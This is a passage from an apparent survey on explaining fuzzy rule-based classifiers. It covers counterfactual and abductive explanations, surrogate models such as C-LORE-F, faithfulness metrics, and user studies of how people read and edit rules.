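Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, describe the usual steps for generating an explanation. Among the rules for the predicted class, the program picks the one with the highest product of weight and matching degree. It then uses a template to put the rule's conditions into a sentence, such as "the beer is an IPA because its colour is amber and its bitterness is medium-high". Researchers call this a factual explanation because it explains the class the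 case actually received.

The second step is trivial if the rules already use the experts' words. It takes more work for a program like FURIA, which gives every condition its own numerical range. Stepin and colleagues used FURIA to classify the beers, so they had to translate its ranges into words. Their program cuts a condition's fuzzy set and the experts' terms at the same height, which leaves a range of numbers for each. It then compares the condition's range with each term's range by dividing the length they share by the length they cover together. It repeats this at 101 heights between 0 and 1 and picks the term that has the highest ratio most often. The chosen term can still be a loose fit. In one of their examples, it has the highest ratio at only 51 of the 101 heights.

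The program can also pick a combination of neighbouring terms, which helps with the mistake in the crisp beer tree, where a brown beer was described as black. Suppose a condition on colour starts to hold at 19.5 and holds fully from 25 to 45. At half height it covers 22.25 to 45. "Black" covers 29 to 45 at that height and scores 0.70, while "brown or black" covers 19 to 45 and scores 0.88. With the more accurate description, a brown beer that satisfies the condition is described as "brown or black" instead of "black".

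The program by Fernández and colleagues also compares a beer with the rest of its class. After explaining why a beer is a stout, it may add, "However, it is not usual for this beer to have a Session strength." The program determines what is usual by applying the classifier's rules to a separate set of beers. The added sentence is therefore about stouts in general and played no part in the decision.

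### When one rule is not enough

A single rule is a natural explanation when it alone determines the class, but it can be a bad one when the classifier adds up the contributions of several rules. Suppose two rules for class A contribute 0.35 and 0.30, and one rule for class B contributes 0.50. Class A wins by 0.65 to 0.50, but the strongest rule is for B, so a program that always reported the strongest rule would give a reason for the losing class. Reporting the strongest rule for A avoids this contradiction, but that rule's 0.35 would not have beaten B's 0.50 without the other rule for A.

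Fernández and colleagues therefore explain additive decisions with as many rules as necessary, and choose the rules by comparing the winning class's total with the totals for the other classes. xai-teacher's *teacher.explanation*, the documentation of a software library that includes this method, calls the result a "minimum robust factual". In the example, it has to include both rules for A. One of the library's simpler methods keeps adding rules as long as their contributions are similar enough. It would probably give the same two rules here, but it doesn't guarantee that the listed rules are enough for the class to win.

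Even the longer explanation leaves out the rule for B, so a reader who sees two reasons for A cannot tell whether B came close or had no support. Merging the rules into one sentence, as in the earlier stout example, loses more information.

### Words that hide degrees

An explanation can repeat the winning rule exactly and still describe the case badly. In the earlier made-up example, one rule assigns amber beers with medium-high bitterness to IPA, and the other assigns straw beers with low-medium bitterness to lager. The rules narrowly classified the beer with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 32 as a lager, by 0.41 to 0.40. The explanation would be that its colour is straw and its bitterness is low-medium. But the beer is amber to a degree of 0.59 and straw only to 0.41, so a drinker who looked at it would probably disagree that its colour is straw.

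Describing each beer by its best-fitting words does not solve the problem. This beer would then be amber with low-medium bitterness, and so would a beer with a colour of 11 and the same bitterness. But the second beer matches the IPA rule to degree 0.40 and the lager rule to only 0.28, so the model classifies it as an IPA. The two beers have the same description but belong to different classes, and a reader who has only the words cannot work out why. The program can print the degrees next to the words, for example "straw (0.41)", but the explanation then loses the simplicity that made words attractive.

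### Attributes that fix the class

A stricter kind of explanation lists attribute values that guarantee the class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the formal definition. Suppose the model f assigns a case with the values v₁ to vₙ to class c. A subset S of the attributes is sufficient if

f(x) = c for every possible case x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

The attributes outside S can take any value without changing the class. The most useful subsets are minimal, meaning that removing any attribute makes them insufficient. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists several names for a minimal subset, including "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation".

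The two beer rules make a simple example. A beer with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 35 matches the IPA rule to 0.59 and the lager rule to 0.38. To find out which attributes are sufficient, one can fix some of them and try to change the class with the others:

| Fixed attributes | A change that alters the class | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| colour | lower the bitterness to 26.75, which is fully low-medium (lager 0.41, IPA 0) | no |
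| bitterness | lower the colour to 5.25, which is fully straw (lager 0.38, IPA 0) | no |
| colour and bitterness | none, since neither rule mentions strength | yes |

Colour and bitterness are both needed to classify the beer, and together they are enough, so its strength is unnecessary. A decision can also have more than one minimal set of sufficient attributes. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) includes an example with two, so a program that reports only one gives a correct reason but omits the other.

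These explanations apply only to exact values. A colour of exactly 10 and a bitterness of exactly 35 guarantee that the model classifies a beer as an IPA, but the labels "amber" and "low-medium" do not, as the beers with colours of 10 and 11 show. The definition also covers every possible combination of values, including ones that no real beer has, so a subset may include an attribute that is needed only to rule out those unreal combinations.

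A simple way to find a minimal subset is to start with all the attributes and try dropping them one at a time, keeping an attribute only if the class could change without it. This takes at most one check per attribute, but each check can be hard because it has to cover all possible cases. It is easy for a single decision tree, because a program only has to look for a branch that fits the fixed values but leads to another class. For classifiers in general, *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* notes that the task is intractable unless P = NP, so no known method avoids running times that become impractical for large models.

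In practice, programs can still compute explanations with guarantees of this kind for many models. PyXAI does so for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Its list of supported models does not include fuzzy rules. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues derive crisp equivalents from fuzzy rules, which might make such explanations possible, but many of these crisp rules compare membership degrees, which ordinary tree programs do not handle.

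Many explanation programs only require a rule to hold nearly always. *MAIRE* (Sharma, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) looks for a range of values for each attribute, so that the rule forms a box around the case being explained. The box's coverage is the share of the data inside it, and its precision is the share of those cases that the model puts in the same class as the case being explained. One box contains people aged 18 to 43 with a high-school education and a capital loss of up to about $1,291. It covers 35 per cent of the data, and the model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for 95 per cent of the people in it.

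Finding the largest box with perfect precision is NP-hard when the number of attributes can grow, so Sharma and colleagues search for a good approximation. *The Shape of Explanations* (2023) calls rules with less than perfect precision "fuzzy explanations", which is confusing because they need not contain any fuzzy sets.

### What would change the class

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another class. It can be in words, as in "it would be a lager if the bitterness were low-medium", or in numbers. Programs produce the two kinds differently, and the two can be false in different ways.

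To give a counterfactual in words, Stepin and colleagues look for the rule for the other class that is closest to the case. They list the degree to which the case belongs to every term and compare this list with a similar one for each rule. Their older method turns all the degrees into 0 or 1 and counts the differences. The example beer then has a 1 for "amber" color and for "medium-high" bitterness, and it differs in four places from the rule for straw beers with low-medium bitterness. If the classifier also had a lager rule for amber beers with low-medium bitterness, the beer would differ from it in only two places, so the program would choose that rule. Their newer method keeps the original degrees and uses straight-line distance, which also distinguishes a barely amber beer from a fully amber one.

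With the extra rule, the counterfactual about bitterness is correct. If only the bitterness changes and a single rule wins, the beer becomes a lager exactly when "low-medium" fits better than "medium-high". Without the extra rule, the closest lager rule also requires straw colour, so the program would write that the beer would be a lager if its colour were straw and its bitterness were low-medium. The colour change is unnecessary, because lowering the bitterness to 32 is enough. But leaving out the colour would make the sentence unreliable, because at a bitterness of 33, "low-medium" already fits better, to a degree of 0.53, and the beer is still an IPA.

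According to the documentation of xai-teacher, guaranteeing the smallest change is difficult with fuzzy rules, so its methods also choose the closest existing rule. They can measure closeness from either the case or the rules in the factual explanation.

To find a numerical counterfactual, Stepin and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for the closest case of the other class. The algorithm starts with 30 candidates, made up of the original beer and random alternatives. A candidate in the other class scores better the closer it is to the original, and any other candidate gets the worst possible score. The algorithm recombines and varies the candidates for up to 1,000 generations. The program then describes how the best candidate differs from the original beer. It calls a change of up to 5 per cent of an attribute's range "slight" and leaves out changes below 0.9 per cent because they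 seem too small to matter.

Leaving out small changes can make the sentence false. Under the two beer rules, the IPA with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 35 is closest to a lager with a colour of about 8.7 and a bitterness of about 34.2. The bitterness differs by only 0.3 per cent of its range, so the program would leave it out and report that the IPA would be a lager if its colour were slightly lighter, at 8.7. But a beer with that colour and the original bitterness matches the IPA rule to 0.43 and the lager rule to 0.38, so it is still an IPA. The program could detect this error by running the classifier again with only the changes it is about to report.

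*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model, distinguishing weak counterfactuals from strong ones. Weak counterfactuals reveal nothing about a model that could have any shape, but they are informative about a decision tree with a known maximum depth. The result does not cover fuzzy rules, but the same reasoning probably applies to them when they are short. After one counterfactual, a reader who knows that a classifier has ten rules and 13 terms can rule out many more possibilities than a reader who knows nothing about the model.

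### Rules that imitate a model near one case

Surrogates add another source of error because their predictions can differ from those of the model they are supposed to explain. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds a small surrogate for each decision. It generates artificial cases similar to the original, runs the model on them, and trains a decision tree on the results. The branch the original case follows becomes the factual explanation, and branches that lead to other classes provide the counterfactuals.

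*Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to fuzzy models under the name C-LORE-F. The surrogate is still a crisp tree, and the fuzzy sets only help to choose the artificial cases. C-LORE-F divides each attribute's range into zones, with boundaries where neighbouring terms cross and where a term starts or stops holding fully. To vary a value, it moves to the middle of a neighbouring zone. For example, 22 lies in a zone from 20 to 25, and the zones on either side run from 15 to 20 and from 25 to 40, so the program tries 17.5 and 32.5. A fixed step would be the same size across the whole scale, even where a single term covers a wide range.

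The designer can also specify that an attribute never changes or changes in only one direction. Age, for instance, can only increase, so the program will not generate the explanation that a patient's risk would be lower if they were ten years younger. The search continues from each artificial case until the model assigns a different class or the program reaches a set number of steps. The program repeats the search around the most similar known case of the other class, so the tree is trained on cases from both sides of the boundary.

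Maaroof and colleagues tested the method on data about credit, income and diabetic eye disease, each with two classes. The models were a fuzzy decision tree and a fuzzy random forest. The table shows how often the surrogate and the model agreed.

| Cases compared | Fuzzy forest: LORE | Fuzzy forest: C-LORE-F | Fuzzy tree: LORE | Fuzzy tree: C-LORE-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the case to be explained | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
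| the artificial cases | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| the counterfactual case | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The second row shows what Maaroof and colleagues call fidelity. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the program trained the surrogate on the same artificial cases. The third row matters most to anyone who wants to act on a counterfactual, such as a patient or loan applicant. With only two classes, a disagreement means that the suggested change would not change the model's decision. For C-LORE-F this happened in about 42 per cent of cases with the fuzzy forest and 59 per cent with the fuzzy tree.

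Counterfactuals were most reliable on the eye disease data, where a medical expert had defined the fuzzy sets. Maaroof and colleagues attribute this to the expert's definitions, which is plausible, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

### Rules that imitate a whole model

*Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) uses fuzzy rules as a surrogate for a whole model. The method starts with all combinations of "low", "medium" and "high" for four to seven attributes. Each combination becomes a rule for the class the model most often gives to matching cases. It then removes weak rules, shortens the others and adds up their weighted votes.

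The program looks for the values of each attribute at which the model's output tends to change, and puts the peaks of the terms halfway between them. On five datasets, this raised agreement with the model from 86.8 to 89.3 per cent, compared with terms based on percentiles of the data. Switching from the minimum to the product made a larger difference, about 11 points. Placing the terms this way makes the rules more faithful to the model, but not to ordinary language. The meaning of "high" blood pressure, for example, would depend on where the model's output changes, even if doctors use the word differently.

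Tekin compared the fuzzy rules with four other methods for explaining random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The comparison used 13 datasets, 12 of them for classification. One of the other methods was a crisp decision tree trained to imitate the model. Another was Anchors, which looks for a short rule around each case and was set to require a precision of at least 95 per cent. The last two, SHAP and LIME, give each attribute a number for its contribution to the output.

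The benchmark's six measures include fidelity, coverage and stability. Fidelity is the share of new cases for which the explanation method predicts the same class as the model. Coverage is the share of cases for which the method makes any prediction. Tekin measured stability by adding random noise of about 1 per cent of each attribute's standard deviation and counting how often the predicted class stayed the same.

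| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules (12 classification tasks) | 0.889 | almost 1 | 0.986 |
| Decision tree (12 classification tasks) | 0.900 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Anchors | 0.963 | 0.228 | – |

The coverage and stability figures for the first two methods are averages over all 13 datasets. SHAP and LIME do not predict classes, so Tekin had to convert their numbers into predictions to compare fidelity, and left both methods out of the stability ranking. The fuzzy rules' average fidelity is 0.878 when the thirteenth dataset is included, but that average mixes two measures. The task in that dataset is to predict a number, so fidelity there is the share of the variation in the model's output that the rules reproduce.

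Anchors has the highest fidelity, but only for the 23 per cent of cases that its rules cover. The fuzzy rules and the decision tree are equivalent to within five percentage points by Tekin's statistical test, which compared a tuned tree with untuned fuzzy rules. After tuning, the fuzzy rules scored 0.904 on five datasets, compared with 0.893 for the tree. But the tree needed only 17 leaves on average, while the fuzzy rule base had 176 rules, about 27 of which matched any given case. A greedy selection cut the rule base to a median of four rules, with a fidelity of 0.873. These small rule sets are probably the most useful result in the benchmark for someone who wants an overview of the model.

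A fidelity of 0.889 means that the rules and the model disagree on about one case in nine, which is the situation Rudin warned about. The figure is also closer to what a trivial explanation would score than it seems. In one of the datasets, on credit card defaults, 78 per cent of people belong to the larger class, so a surrogate that always named that class would agree with a reasonable model most of the time.

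Stability counts only changes in the predicted class, so a method could give a completely different rule after a tiny change in the data and still score 1 if both rules led to the same class.

Tekin also tested explanations that use only the strongest rule for each case. Their fidelity, or agreement with the original model, was 0.892, about 99 per cent of the full rule base's fidelity with the same models. This suggests that the strongest rule seldom points to the wrong class. However, these figures do not show how often the strongest rule misrepresents the rule base's own decision, because two sets of predictions can each match the model in about 90 per cent of cases and still disagree with each other in up to 20 per cent.

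When the matching rules favour different classes, the surrogate also produces a warning. Tekin finds that this disagreement correlates moderately with the model's uncertainty (0.42), but is much weaker than the model's probabilities at identifying its errors. Ranking predictions by disagreement placed a wrong prediction above a right one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when ranking by the probabilities.

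The fuzzy rules failed badly on some tasks. When a random forest had learned that the class depends on whether two attributes have the same sign, the fuzzy rules reached a fidelity of 0.74. Neither attribute alone predicts the class, so a program that examines them separately cannot place the terms well. On a house-price task, the rules reproduced 42 per cent of the variation in the model's output, compared with 84 per cent for the decision tree.

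High fidelity would not prove that the rules give the model's reasons, either. One of Tekin's datasets, about whether defendants will reoffend, includes race. Some of the surrogate's rules mention race, and Tekin considers it an advantage that they can reveal a model's reliance on it. The models had access to race but, as in Rudin's example, the rules could mention it even if a model gave it little weight. Tekin leaves a comparison with models trained without race for later work.

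### What a faithfulness score establishes

There are many other ways to score faithfulness, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines eight of them. It covers explanations that select attributes or give each one a number, as SHAP and LIME do, but not rule-based surrogates, which raise the same questions.

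They construct a model with four attributes that gives one case a score of 20. Removing one attribute at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the attributes different numbers, and each selects the two with the highest numbers.

| Numbers for the four attributes | Selected attributes | Error in predicting the effect of removing one attribute | Score with only the selected attributes | Fall in score without the selected attributes |
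|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 6 | 19 |

The first explanation best predicts the effect of removing a single attribute. The second selects the pair that preserves most of the score, and the third selects the pair whose removal lowers the score the most. All three measurements are correct, but they test different claims, and a list of two attributes does not show which claim is meant.

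Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement whose details are partly left open. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make a correct claim about the model, but people still have to decide what that claim is, which alternative cases to test it on, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation should guide these decisions.

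When C-LORE-F was used to explain the fuzzy forest, its surrogate agreed with the model on every case to be explained but on only 58 per cent of the counterfactual cases. A developer could cite the first score and call the explanations perfectly faithful, but an applicant who relied on the counterfactuals would have good reason to object. Tekin's fidelity score supports the claim that the rules predict the model's class for most cases like those in the data. It does not show that changing an attribute in a rule would change the model's decision.

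Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to American lenders, who must give the main reasons when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by taking the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's, then dividing it among the factors that contribute to it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors would. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check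 it.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work in general. If two faults are each enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would identify neither.

Removing one condition often cancels a whole fuzzy rule, because the conditions work together, and two rules for the same class are often each enough without the other. Any single importance score for an attribute therefore depends heavily on how the method divides credit among attributes. When the fuzzy rules are the classifier, a designer can avoid choosing how to divide the credit by testing exactly what the explanation claims. For a factual explanation, the designer checks whether the listed rules are enough to outscore the rules for every other class. For a counterfactual, the designer changes the values as described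 and reruns the classifier.

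## How well people understand and use explanations made of rules

A faithful explanation can still fail if people misread it. In most experiments on this problem, participants see crisp rules and try to predict the model's output or work out what would change it. Some studies also ask people how much they like or trust an explanation. Researchers less often test whether rules help people find a model's mistakes.

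### Rules that depend on their order

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, compared two ways of arranging rules. A decision list joins its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. A decision set has no "else", so people can read its rules in any order. The researchers learned a 12-rule set and an 11-rule list from the same medical records, then showed each of 47 students on a data mining course either the set or the list.

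The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough for a diagnosis. For example, smoking and a respiratory illness are not enough to diagnose lung cancer if the rule also requires the patient to be at least 50. In two more questions, the students described in their own words which patients have a certain disease according to the rules.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
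|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students who had the list often forgot that a rule applies only if the earlier rules fail. They still answered most of the true-or-false questions correctly, so a test with only such questions would not have shown how poorly they understood the model as a whole.

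In a decision set, two rules for different diseases can match the same patient, and the model then uses the rule that did better on the training data. A patient who matches no rule gets a default class. The tie-break or the default settled 14 to 22 per cent of cases in the researchers' datasets, but a student could apparently write a correct description without mentioning either. Fuzzy rules conflict with each other much more often, so these results probably overstate how well people could predict a fuzzy classifier from its rules.

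Wang (2018), in *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations*, shortened rule sets by allowing several values in one condition. One rule can then cover people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced, which would otherwise take eight rules. Sixty-six students used models from five rule learners to predict whether people would default on their credit cards, classifying two people with each model. An answer counted as correct if it matched the model's output.

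The students were most accurate with Wang's rules and with another unordered rule set, and least accurate with a decision list. They needed less than half as much time for Wang's rules as for those of two older programs, RIPPER and CBA. But Wang's models were smaller, with 10 conditions on average, compared with 23 for RIPPER and 35 for CBA, so the experiment doesn't show whether the multiple values themselves helped. The decision list came last in accuracy even though it had only 15 conditions. Wang suspects its "else if" structure was the reason, which would fit the earlier result, although Lakkaraju and colleagues count CBA's rules as an ordered list too.

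### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Models from different programs differ in many ways at once, so Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote decision sets by hand for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and varied each property separately. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

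The participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one against the rules, or worked out whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
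| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing the concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm". New concepts slowed people down significantly in both settings, while length had a significant effect in only one and repetition had none in either. Surprisingly, people were faster when the rules wrote a concept out each time than when they defined a name for it. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because readers have to look in two places when there is a definition, and they leave open whether familiar concepts would have the same effect. A drinker who knows what "amber" looks like presumably reads the word without delay, but one who has to look up its numerical limits is in much the same position as these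 participants.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, even with ten lines. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations mostly slowed them down. The what-if questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than the predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

### Rules compared with weights

The main alternative to rules is a weighted sum, and earlier experiments have had mixed results on which is easier to use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) mention one experiment in which rules from Anchors helped people predict a model's output with less effort, and broader studies in which weights from LIME did better.

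For their own comparison, the researchers trained neural networks to separate good wines from poor ones and edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using six attributes for each task. They trained decision trees and weighted sums to imitate the networks. The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights, or a hybrid that switched between the two at random. Another 300 people had failed the comprehension questions, so the results describe people who could already read these explanations. The researchers report 27,600 trials in all.

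Each participant first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory, and saw the network's answer after each one. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Following the explanation perfectly would give it 90 per cent of the time, because the researchers chose the cases so that the explanation agreed with the network that often.

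People predicted 78.7 per cent of the outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine when they could see the tree, but only 63.9 per cent on both tasks from memory. People in the weights and hybrid groups did about as well from memory as when they could see the explanation.

Whether rules or weights worked better therefore depended on the situation. Rules scored higher for mushrooms with the explanation in view (78.7 per cent, against 65.6 for weights), but lower for wine from memory (63.9 per cent, against 72.3). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data contain more relationships that a simple sum cannot capture. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves, which may have helped.

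In the second part, participants had 40 attempts to change the network's output by altering one attribute as little as possible. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts with weights but only 26.8 per cent with rules. For mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

Misunderstanding does not fully explain the low score for rules. The people given rules made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past a threshold they remembered from the tree. But the tree is only a surrogate for the network, so, as with C-LORE-F, a change that works in the tree may leave the network's output unchanged.

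### Why rules are hard to remember

Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud as they reasoned with these explanations. Some students given weights did rough multiplication and addition. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only which attributes counted for or against a class. Students given rules followed the tree from the top. When they had to change the output, they usually moved the first or last attribute on the path past its threshold. Some students repeated a change they had made before.

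The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using an explanation. It can recall a fact more easily if it has used that fact often or recently. For predictions, it chooses between strategies by the value

chance of a correct answer − γ × time needed

where γ expresses how much the person minds spending time. After the researchers had adjusted three numbers for each participant, including γ, the simulated accuracies closely followed the real ones across 12 conditions, with a correlation of 0.91. This shows that the theory can account for the results, but it isn't an independent prediction, because the adjustments used the same participants' answers.

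CoXAM offers a plausible reason why rules are harder to remember. Its memory stores a tree as separate facts: the attribute and threshold of each test, where each branch leads, and the class at each leaf. A full tree with three levels has 7 tests with two facts each, 14 branches and 8 leaves, for a total of 36 facts. A weighted sum of six attributes needs only six. Forgetting one fact about a tree can also make the rest of a path useless. With a weighted sum, someone who forgets the exact weight of alcohol may still remember that more alcohol counts in a wine's favour.

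When both kinds of explanation were available for wine, the simulation selected rules over weights because following them took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1, even though weights were slightly more accurate. According to the simulation, about 43 per cent of the rule group's attempts to change the output came from repeating an earlier change, which was the least successful strategy. Both results are inferences from the simulation, not reports from the 340 participants.

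### "Seven plus or minus two"

People who design rules often limit each one to seven conditions, plus or minus two. The number comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Wang uses the same number as a reason to limit how many attributes a whole model has, and the usual maximum of nine linguistic terms per attribute also comes from research on memory.

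An item in Miller's sense can combine several conditions. Lage and colleagues give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which has nine letters but only three items for anyone who recognises the American agencies. Similarly, "amber colour and medium-high bitterness" may be one item for a brewer who recognises it as the usual description of an IPA, and two or more for a newcomer.

Miller's limit of seven also concerns memory, so it is too strict for rules that people can look at. Participants in the alien experiments could use ten lines without a significant loss of accuracy. For rules that people have to remember, the limit is too generous. In the wine and mushroom experiment, accuracy was 11 to 15 percentage points lower when the tree was out of sight, even though no path through a tree had more than three conditions.

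Small differences in size mattered little in these experiments. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two levels and trees with three, although the latter can have twice as many leaves. But neither experiment tested explanations with more than ten lines or eight leaves, so they are not evidence that people could use a rule base with 33 rules, such as the typical small version of FLARE, let alone the 176 rules of Tekin's surrogate.

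### When longer rules are more convincing

People may also judge a rule without applying it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish a rule's plausibility from how easily people can apply it. A model that puts every case in the largest class is as short as possible and anyone can apply it, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

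Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about learned rules in four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people preferred longer ones. They connect this with the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed statement more probable than a general one, although adding a detail can never make a statement more probable.

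Participants in the alien experiments did rate longer explanations as harder to use. But they had to answer questions with them, and Lage and colleagues point out that working faster meant a higher rate of pay. The two results are compatible, because extra conditions can make a rule both slower to apply and more convincing. A designer who chose rule length by asking people which rules they believed could end up with rules that are harder to use. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also note that people's ratings of explanations often do not correlate with tests of their understanding.

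Another risk is that a simpler explanation describes a different model. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a formula that predicts loan defaults from 42 attributes and reduced it to a rule with seven, each described only as "high" or "low". They also turned such formulas into scorecards, which give points for each condition, and tallies, which count the conditions that hold. Finance professionals and AI researchers found simpler forms easier to read, though their preferences varied with their profession. However, a simplified rule could still classify well but no longer agree with the original formula.

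### Letting people edit the rules

In the experiments so far, people could not change the rules. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let participants rewrite the rules and changed the model to match. They recruited 43 people through a university mailing list for three tasks: judging whether a person's income is high, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had four or five readable attributes, such as age, living area or cholesterol.

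For each task, every participant received a small decision tree as background knowledge. The researchers trained the tree on one part of the data and the AI model on another so that the two would conflict. They split the data on people by gender and the data on houses by age.

Fifteen participants could only read a tree that imitated the model. Fourteen wrote and edited their own rules, and a program converted the rules into an equivalent neural network, which became the new model. The other 14 did the same with CoExplain, a tool that also suggests better thresholds or a different arrangement of the tree.

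The conversion to a neural network replaces each sharp threshold with a gradual one. If two conditions hold to degrees p and q, their fuzzy "and" holds to degree max(0, p + q − 1), rather than the minimum or product of p and q, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5. Gradient descent can then adjust the user's thresholds, although the user sees only crisp rules.

After any editing, the participants estimated the model's output for 20 cases per task, first without seeing the rules and then with the rules in view. Chen and colleagues call the share of correct estimates "user-AI faithfulness". Despite the name, it measures how well a person can predict the model, not whether the explanation matches it. They checked that match separately and found that the trees agreed with the networks in about 97 per cent of cases.

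| Task | Reading only | Editing alone | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Both editing groups did much better than the readers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

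Another, simpler reason is that the readers had to predict a model that contradicted their background knowledge, whereas the editors had to predict one built from their own rules. Editing may have taught people about the model, but it also moved the model towards what they already thought, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A further experiment could do so by giving the edited rules to new participants with the same background knowledge. If these readers predicted the model as well as the people who wrote the rules, the generation effect would explain little of the improvement.

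Editing also affected the model's accuracy:

| Accuracy on new cases | Reading only | Editing alone | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original model's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Like the background knowledge | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

The edited models were better for the kind of people or houses that the participants had learned about, and worse for the other kind. Most participants who edited alone preferred rules that made sense to them, even when other rules were more accurate. One felt that the more she concentrated on accuracy, the less she used logic.

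Participants often knew which attributes they wanted to use but had trouble choosing thresholds, such as what counts as a normal resting blood pressure. CoExplain's suggestions helped, and its users spent 3.4 minutes editing on average, compared with 7.2 minutes for those who worked alone. Linguistic terms could also help, since an expert could define "high blood pressure" once and users could then write rules without choosing a number.

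### Finding errors and trusting wrong outputs

Predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the model is wrong. The alien experiments included questions that asked people to check an output, but only against the rules, so someone who saw nothing wrong with the pneumonia project's asthma rule could still answer them correctly. Lage and colleagues leave to future work how their basic tasks relate to finding errors and deciding when to trust a model.

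The editing study offers some indirect evidence that people can spot a suspicious rule, at least on a familiar subject. One participant who could only read the rules noticed a branch in which more bedrooms lowered the predicted price of a house, and thought it made no sense. But people can also replace a good rule with a worse one. The edited models were less accurate on the original kind of data because the researchers had given participants background knowledge that did not fit those cases.

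Readable explanations might also make people trust wrong outputs. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the advice too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. The study concerns explanations of clinical advice in general, so it is only weak evidence about explanations made of rules.

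In the editing study, a participant who used CoExplain said that the model's predictions agreed with his own and that he could trust them. Agreement is a poor reason to trust a model that contains the person's own rules, because the model will tend to repeat that person's mistakes. CoExplain's users also accepted about 90 per cent of its suggested edits, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that people accepted them too readily. Chen and colleagues warn about overconfidence and over-reliance, but they did not test whether editing or reading rules made people more likely to accept a wrong output.

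## How people respond to explanations in fuzzy terms

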